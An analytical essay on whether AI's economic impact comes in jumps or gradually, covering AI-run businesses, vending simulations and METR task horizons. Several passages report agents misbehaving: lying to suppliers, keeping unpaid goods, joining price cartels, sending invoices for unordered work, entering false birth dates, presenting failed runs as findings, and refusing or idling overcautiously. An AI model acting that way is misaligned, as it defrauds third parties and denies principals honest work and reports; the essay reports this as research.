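The total value AI delivers can rise smoothly even if its value in each kind of work jumps. For example, a thousand kinds of work might have equal value, each with a logistic curve as steep as the one above, and with thresholds spread evenly between competence 0 and 2. AI would then deliver half of the possible value at a competence of 1.0 and 60% at 1.2. The total would grow by a factor of 1.2, as the multiplier explanation predicts, even though AI had gone from mostly useless to mostly useful in about a hundred kinds of work.

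Language models may also improve smoothly on average while learning individual things suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of discrete chunks, which it learns roughly in order of how often they are useful. If the *k*-th chunk is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+*α*)), then after a model has learned the first *n*, the chunks it hasn't learned still cause an error of about *n*^(−*α*). That error falls smoothly as *n* grows, although the model gains each chunk all at once. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) followed groups of similar examples separately and found such jumps, which the average over all the examples had hidden.

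The same remedy should work for the economy. Researchers could follow several hundred kinds of work separately and measure how much each gains after a new release. If every kind gains about 20%, that favours the multiplier. If one kind in ten is transformed and the rest hardly change, there are many thresholds. Mertens and colleagues report averages by task length and by job family, which can't settle this because each average covers many different tasks. Even a jump on one task may not come from gaining a single missing skill, since several partial skills can arrive together, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out.

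If the thresholds are spread evenly, individual occupations could be disrupted suddenly while the economy as a whole changes gradually. The whole economy would change suddenly only if the thresholds were bunched together, which would happen if most kinds of work required the same skill that AI lacks, such as learning on the job. Much of the dispute between the threshold and multiplier explanations therefore depends on how many kinds of work share a bottleneck.

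### New models and wider adoption arrive together

Outside experiments, the factors seldom change one at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents using an early version of the next model then reproduced the proof. Both the model and the number of agents had changed. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried it with one agent, so it is unknown how much the additional agents contributed.

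Competence also affects adoption directly. In the model by Gans, a user who can't see where an AI is reliable starts using it only when its average quality passes a threshold, so *a* depends on *c*. The model also suggests a way to separate competence from adoption. A tool that shows where the AI is reliable makes improvements in the AI more valuable below the threshold, but the tool and a better AI become substitutes above it. If such tools stopped making much difference just as use was rising, that would suggest users had crossed the threshold.

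Slow adoption can look like a capability threshold. Lewis wonders whether earlier models were already good enough to transform programming, and only the products and programmers' habits had to catch up. A newer model available by then would get the credit for the change. To test this, one could put the old model into today's tools and give it to programmers who have learned to work with agents. If they do nearly as well with it as with the newer model, adoption was the bottleneck. If they do only as well as they did when the old model was new, the bottleneck was the model's capability.

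### A threshold that is always just ahead

When a new model fails to transform the economy, someone who believes in the threshold can say that the threshold must be slightly higher. That may be true, but if they say it after every release, no result could refute their view.

A more cautious prediction loses less support when no jump comes, but it also gains less when one does. Suppose the believer described earlier gives each release a 40% chance of a jump, while a more cautious one thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten releases. Belief in each version starts at 33%. If the first release brings a jump, belief in the bold version rises to 73% and belief in the cautious version to only 40%. If instead the first five releases bring no jump, the bold version falls to 5% and the cautious one to 27%. If someone won't give any probability, misses don't weaken their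 view, but a jump wouldn't support it either.

Defenders of the other explanations can also explain away contrary evidence. If effects fail to come, someone who blames slow adoption can always say that firms need a few more years. If a jump does come, a believer in the multiplier can say that competence must have jumped too, which is hard to dispute without an agreed scale for competence.

Dated, numerical predictions make this harder. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models will do 88% to 97% of the text-based tasks in their study acceptably by 2030. Others can repeat their method. But the forecast assumes that past progress continues, and they call it an upper bound, so a shortfall would be only weak evidence against the rising tide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses another marker, whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development.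 As of September 2026, the company's internal measures did not show one. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

The choice of measure also matters, because the same progress can look fast or slow. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while success at any given length rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Success hardly depends on task length in their data, so a gain of two percentage points is enough to double the length. They prefer to track success rates because an almost flat curve of success against length could give a spectacular doubling time with virtually no additional automation.

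A useful prediction would name the measure, the date, what must stay fixed and the probability. A believer in the threshold might give a 40% chance that, in some twelve-month period before the end of 2028, autonomous revenue will grow tenfold and pass $1 billion a year while the number of running agents no more than triples. A believer in the multiplier might predict that no new model at an unchanged price will more than double what firms gain from AI within six months. Someone who thinks it is too early might predict that firms which keep a 2026 model for three years will get at least three times as much value from each dollar of computing at the end as at the start.

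## Can AI agents make money on their own?

An agent that earned money could buy computing, services and people's work, so earning money is the most direct way for an AI system to gain power. It is also a good test of competence, because customers judge the work when they spend their own money on it, and earnings have no upper limit, whereas most test scores stop at 100%. Because agents are easy to copy, one profitable business could soon become a thousand. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human intervention as "a striking new actor in economic and political life". The tens of billions of dollars that AI companies earn don't count here, because people direct the work.

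In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a commercial replacement for the Turing test. An AI would pass if it could turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. A person could still open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would have to design the product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing. No published experiment with real customers has come close to passing.

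Profit after all costs, including the computing that runs the agent, is a better measure than revenue. An agent that sells $10 of goods for $9 will find plenty of buyers but lose money on each sale.

### An office shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

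The agent lost money. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

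Anthropic then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a web browser and proper records of its customers and costs. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and rarely had a week with a negative profit margin anymore, according to a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

It is unclear how much of this came from the better models. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The staff had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts. A second agent acting as chief executive helped little. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots,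 as copies of a model do when they vote.

People still approved the purchases, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. The agents were once ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a machine talked its agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs nevertheless believes that by the end of 2025 the best models could run real vending machines at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the firm's own account. Anthropic's report doesn't give the cost of running the models, so it is unclear whether the office machines would have been profitable after that cost.

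### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the record, ending the year with an average of $15,515, 31 times its starting money. The successive records fit a straight line well, rising by about $822 a month. According to technews, models struggled to carry out several actions in a row in late 2024, when Andon Labs began work on the original version of the test, and Claude Opus 4 became the first to beat the human baseline in May 2025.

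Models that do better on other tests don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.1, about as good as the model behind the Fermat proof, ended with only $5,422, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of computing at $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol ended with $14,428. Net of computing costs and the initial $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800.

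### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. Luna had a three-year lease, $100,000 (the sum in Suleyman's test) and the goal of turning a profit. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

After about four months, less than $62,000 was left. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop had sold about 800 products for roughly $25,000, while computing alone had cost about $26,000. Luna offered a book for $48 although the label underneath showed a regular price of $25. It required customers to ask for every price by telephone, until the staff ignored the instruction and put up price tags. It had also failed to get a permit for the awning and the shop sign, and one employee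 said a human manager would have gotten one long ago.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money spent went to one-time setup costs, so those early figures are weak evidence of whether the café could support itself. The November figures are better evidence. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten purchases at $8 each would bring in $80, which is less than a barista's pay for a day.

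Neither business had made a profit by the latest reports. Andon Labs points to high rent and wages as reasons. It also thinks each better model has improved how the agents run the businesses, and expects both to become profitable eventually.

### Three days to start a business

An online business avoids most of the rent and wages. Bottleneck Labs, another firm that tests agents, first gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The agent brought in no new revenue, and the trial lost $447. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that bot detectors kept the agent from posting on Reddit and other sites, while login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It ended up spending $99.50 on 50 testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app.

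The firm then gave seven leading models $300 each, an unlocked computer, a bank account and a payment service, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports that the only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on inference, the computing needed to run the models. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors. Most of the agents were inactive more than half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

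On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published results from 15 more online businesses in a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each had to think up and run five businesses, with $1,000 for each, and sell to real customers. The trial lasted 77 hours, under conditions described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not contact strangers with offers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and could not sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

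| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before inference costs. The model that sold nothing lost the least. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers who wanted to pay. Fable mainly sold printed funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits, but spent far more on advertising.

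Fable was far from supporting itself. Its five businesses lost $1,013 and took in $698, so they must have spent about $1,711 and earned back 41 cents for each dollar spent. The permit business did best, earning back about 70 cents per dollar. Like the agent that lives on its earnings, a business needs to earn more than a dollar for each dollar it spends before it makes sense to copy it.

### Simulated profits and real losses

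Simulated businesses have been making steadily more money, while nearly all the real ones still lose money. One reason is that the simulation supplies the customers. The simulated machine's sales depend on factors like price, weather and the day of the week, so the agent only has to stock it well and charge sensible prices. The machines in Anthropic's offices also had customers nearby, and machines like these are the only real businesses here that reportedly became profitable. The shop, the café and the online businesses all had to attract customers, and most attracted very few.

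Computing also costs far more in a real business. The San Francisco shop spent about $26,000 on it in four months. At that rate, a year would cost $78,000, nearly 100 times as much as a simulated year with Astra. A simulated agent can skip the hours in which nothing happens, but Luna was instructed to work around the clock, and it had cameras to watch and a telephone to answer. If cheaper models had cut the computing bill to an eighth, the shop would have saved about $23,000, but its budget would still have shrunk by about $15,000.

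Under the threshold explanation, finding customers could be a missing skill without which the others earn nothing. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698, close to the $1,711 it spent, and the permit business would have made a profit of nearly $300. So a moderate gain in one skill might turn a business nobody would copy into one that an owner would copy as often as possible. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out the cost of inference and any extra cost of filling the orders. With only 11 sales, luck could also have halved Fable's revenue or increased it by more than half. Two funeral orders supplied nearly half of the revenue.

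The multiplier explanation fits the straight line in the simulation well. If it is right, real-world losses should shrink gradually as models improve, and some businesses will start to make a small profit. A change from loss to profit alone is therefore not evidence for a threshold, since steadily growing income eventually exceeds any fixed cost. Revenue growth after that change would distinguish the two explanations. If there is a threshold, owners will be able to copy profitable agents widely and autonomous revenue will jump, whereas under the multiplier explanation each new copy will find a slightly worse opportunity than the last, and revenue will grow much as it did before.

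Bottleneck's experiments give the too-early explanation its best support. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't advertise because websites are designed to keep bots out, and it couldn't use one of its payment cards because the bank's service was broken. A human of the same ability would have had neither problem. The explanation fits Andon Labs' businesses less well, because they had working accounts, and the shop and the café also had premises and human staff. Fable made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7%, which means nearly 650 clicks, so hundreds of people saw what it offered and decided against buying. When customers can buy but don't, the problem is more likely to be the product, the price or the way the agent presents them.

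None of this rules out the too-early explanation, because these experiments had no human comparison group. Many people would also lose money if they had three days and $1,000 to start a business.

### Short trials, strict rules and cheating

In a three-day trial, a few days of sales have to cover all the setup costs. There is also little time to learn which advertisements work, and none for satisfied customers to come back or tell their friends. A loss over 77 hours is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it does little to tell them apart. The shop and the café are better evidence because they have been running for months, although novelty probably helped them. *On Running a Real Business*, written for the shop's own website 13 days after opening, concedes that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI.

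The ban on contacting strangers may have mattered less than the rule against selling what a chatbot could provide, which excluded much of what these models do best. Many small firms find their first clients by contacting strangers, but Bottleneck's agents were free to do so and sent 2,797 emails without making a sale. One agent, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of people looking for work and sent them so many offers to rewrite their CVs that one recipient complained in public.

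Some results reflect what a model was willing to do more than what it could do. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away an actor who wanted to work as Santa and was available in time. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, and Andon Labs thinks this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. As long as every business loses money, the agent that does least ranks highest by profit, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would earn the most if it tried.

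Other agents cheated. When an email service blocked the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it began sending strangers invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck cancelled all the invoices. If a few recipients had paid, the trial would have recorded revenue that was no evidence of competence.

Dishonesty may also inflate simulated profits. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in its simulation. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made up a number on purpose. Opus once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these lower figures. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. In a real business, such habits would eventually bring lawsuits or drive suppliers away. But lying can't be the main reason for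 high scores, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

### Human staff and legal owners

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the firm's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. In the café, the agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. But it is not always clear whether the staff are carrying out decisions or making them. A clerk at the San Francisco shop told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the shop's AI, to look for something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended.

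Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). This is a sensible protection for employees, but it makes the shop's results harder to interpret. The clerks' common sense probably saved some sales, such as those the shop would have lost without price tags. If the shop becomes profitable, someone will have to work out how much the clerks contributed to the profit.

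The law is another obstacle, because an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't own money or sign a contract in its own name. Banks must also know which person or company is behind an account. Even ordinary sign-up forms are designed for human applicants. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on such forms, while Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". An agent could hold cryptocurrency, since that takes only a secret key, or act through a front company, as Sotala foresaw. But most landlords, card companies and advertising platforms will want a customer they can take to court.

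This doesn't explain the losses, because the companies running the experiments supplied the accounts, but it matters more for power. If Fable's permit business became profitable, the money would belong to the account's owner, who could withdraw it and switch the agent off.

### What competition would do to the profits

Even a very able agent might earn little, because other people can run the same model. Suppose a small market yields *M* dollars a month after all costs except computing, and an agent costs *F* dollars a month to run. If *n* equally good agents share the market, each makes a profit of

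*M*/*n* − *F*.

With *M* at $5,000 and *F* at $500, a single agent makes $4,500 a month. Five agents make $500 each, and ten make nothing, because the entire $5,000 pays for computing. A thousand would lose $495 each. If the agents also cut their prices to attract customers, *M* shrinks, and fewer than ten agents are enough to eliminate profits.

Andon Labs tested this by having three models run vending machines at the same location.

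| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition cost the three models 22% of their combined money, though none of them had become worse at running a machine. Agents can avoid some of this loss by fixing prices, which is illegal in most countries. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always decided against it.

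The companies that agents depend on would take a share too. All 12 sales in Make Me a Million-Bench came through Google ads, which Google sells by auction. If a thousand agents bid for the same clicks, they would push up the price until most of the profit went to Google.

Competition therefore makes profit a poor measure of agents' ability once they become good at business. Restaurants survive on thin margins even when their cooks are skilled. If many able agents entered a trade, prices there should fall towards the cost of computing, and human-run firms should lose customers. Researchers should watch for both, because either could happen while the agents made almost no profit.

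Competition among agents can't explain their losses so far, because the agents had almost no revenue in trades where human-run firms find enough customers to stay open.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would last a year and give a hundred agents $100,000 each, the amount in Suleyman's test. A smaller sum could easily run out, because Bottleneck's agents each used about $400 of computing in three days, or nearly $49,000 a year. The experiment would cost at most $10 million in starting money, roughly an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

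Giving a hundred people the same money, tools and rules as the agents would show how hard the task is. The accounts should include the cost of inference at list prices and any unpaid help from the organisers at a normal wage. An independent auditor should exclude revenue from fraud, from the agents' owners, and from customers attracted by publicity about the experiment. The organisers would also have to record every time a person changed or overruled a business decision.

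Half of the agents should keep the same model all year, while the other half switch to each better model as it comes out. Both halves should have the same computing budget. If profits kept growing for the agents with the frozen model as they built up customers and suppliers, and matched the other half's profits, that would support the too-early explanation.

Among a hundred businesses, a few will probably make money by luck. The organisers should therefore start the most profitable one again somewhere new before they conclude anything from it. If it succeeds again, they can make ten copies, then a hundred, then a thousand. Some copies should sell the same product in the same market, which would show how quickly competition uses up the profit. The rest should be free to choose another product or city.

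The results would give a value for *b*, which measures how much extra copies help. A thousand copies would earn about 126 times as much as one if *b* is 0.7, but only about eight times as much if it is 0.3. Agents that can find new markets should have a *b* close to 1 until they begin to run out of good opportunities. At a profit of $1,000 a month each, a thousand copies would make $12 million a year. That is far too little to affect any national statistic, but the owner could spend it on many more copies.

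## Do longer task horizons turn into work that clients accept?

Most of the businesses that agents have run failed to attract customers. Freelance projects avoid that problem because the client has already described the job, and the agent only has to do it well enough. In mid-2026, an agent that set a new record on real freelance projects did acceptable work on only about one in six. That is fewer than task horizons would suggest. Since 2019, the length of task at which the best agents succeed half the time has grown from two seconds to about a working week.

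### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Scores on AI tests were rising fast, but it was unclear what they meant in practice, so METR looked for a way to compare AI systems with people.

To measure time horizons, METR first times people on the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who completed it successfully. If three people succeed in one,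 two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

Each agent then tries every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the logistic curve that METR fits to the results. In simpler notation, an agent's chance of success at a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

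The horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent takes, although agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Work that people could easily divide also doesn't count as one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon therefore comes close to measuring competence apart from speed and copyability.

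At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies would help little with the tasks it always fails, but a client who knew in advance which tasks it always completes could safely hand those over.

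### From two seconds to a working week

METR's first results, in March 2025, covered models going back to 2019 and showed the task horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

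| Model | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes to an hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 to 3.6 hours, depending on the set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | a working week |

By early 2026, METR's test set had few tasks left that the best models always failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that the set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The author no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In May, METR added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

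*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated the earlier task-horizon measurements with new tests, including tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the pace METR first reported.

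The update also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. This is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research.

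### From even odds to reliable work

Few clients would hire somebody who fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one at a higher success rate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The length of task at which it succeeds with probability *p* is then

*h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

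This is the arithmetic of compounding errors again, with minutes in place of steps. It implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 13 hours, and a 99% chance only if the task takes 35 minutes or less.

METR's measurements suggest a steeper fall than Ord's model predicts. When the results for GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The table applies both conversions to a 40-hour horizon, with the steepness of METR's curve taken from GPT-5's two figures.

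| Success rate | Ord's model | METR's curve, as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

Ord's model treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. But if an agent always fails a third of the tasks at a given length, it can't reach an 80% success rate there, and the client has to give it much shorter tasks to get that rate.

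The choice of curve also accounts for some of the difference. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. For a 50% horizon of nine hours, Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is fairly close to METR's new estimate.

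METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would make the result unreliable. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a mistake in its design, no agent could score 99%. The 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace.

If that is right, high reliability follows 50% reliability after a fixed delay. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would do week-long tasks with 99% reliability about 22 months after they first did half of them. With GPT-5's steeper fall in reliability, the delay would be about 29 months.

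### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last column converts them into numbers of projects.

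| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the test came out in late 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate rose sixfold in less than a year. Some of the increase probably came from better tools rather than better models. For the last three models, the organisers provided a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and adding the critic improved the results.

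Fable 5's budget was at most $150 per project, so each acceptable piece of work cost at most about $950 in computing, not including the cost of finding it among the five or so unacceptable ones.

The failures weren't always obvious. One project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed block. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional.

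To save money, the organisers tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it accepted about as many of the older models' projects as people did, then used it on two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, people rejected nearly two thirds of the projects it accepted. A firm therefore couldn't run a thousand copies on such a project and rely on this judge to pick the best result. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress.

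The center also tried to calculate task horizons from these projects but couldn't, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professional longer, and if anything did slightly better. They failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. Mertens and colleagues also found that success depended only weakly on length, though in their data longer tasks were somewhat harder. The length of the work doesn't seem to be what stops agents from doing most freelance projects.

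### Ordinary work at Epoch, OpenAI and Google

Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results against the standards it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

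In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the points it earns may be the easy ones. Every output would have needed revision or been useless. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who trusted the report would have learned something false, and finding the mistake required going through the experiment.

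The agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one. A reader of the article pointed to similar failures on the Remote Labor Index. In an early round, about 46% of the failed projects fell below professional standards and 36% were incomplete or malformed.

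The result was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four others in November, and none met the employee standard.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its own research staff's use of agents. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. METR's tests suggest that agents have even odds of completing tasks that take a working week, which is 10 to 20 times as long as the tasks on which OpenAI's agents had roughly even odds.

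The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those it extrapolates from METR's data for the same models. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper's figures imply that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

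Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on data like these instead of tests, and he has a good case when it comes to predicting how much work agents will take over. But the 80% horizon is a harsh measure of everyday work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or badly described, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The 46% figure is less sensitive to this problem, but it still puts the horizon for real research work at a small fraction of METR's figure.

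### Criticisms of the horizon, and METR's answers

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects this reading and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because its test tasks are much tidier than real work. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark them. In follow-up studies, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole of their work than when a program marked it.

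METR's timings also come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the project would need less time. This may explain part of the gap with OpenAI, whose staff know their own code. A job they estimate would take them three hours might take a newcomer a day or two.

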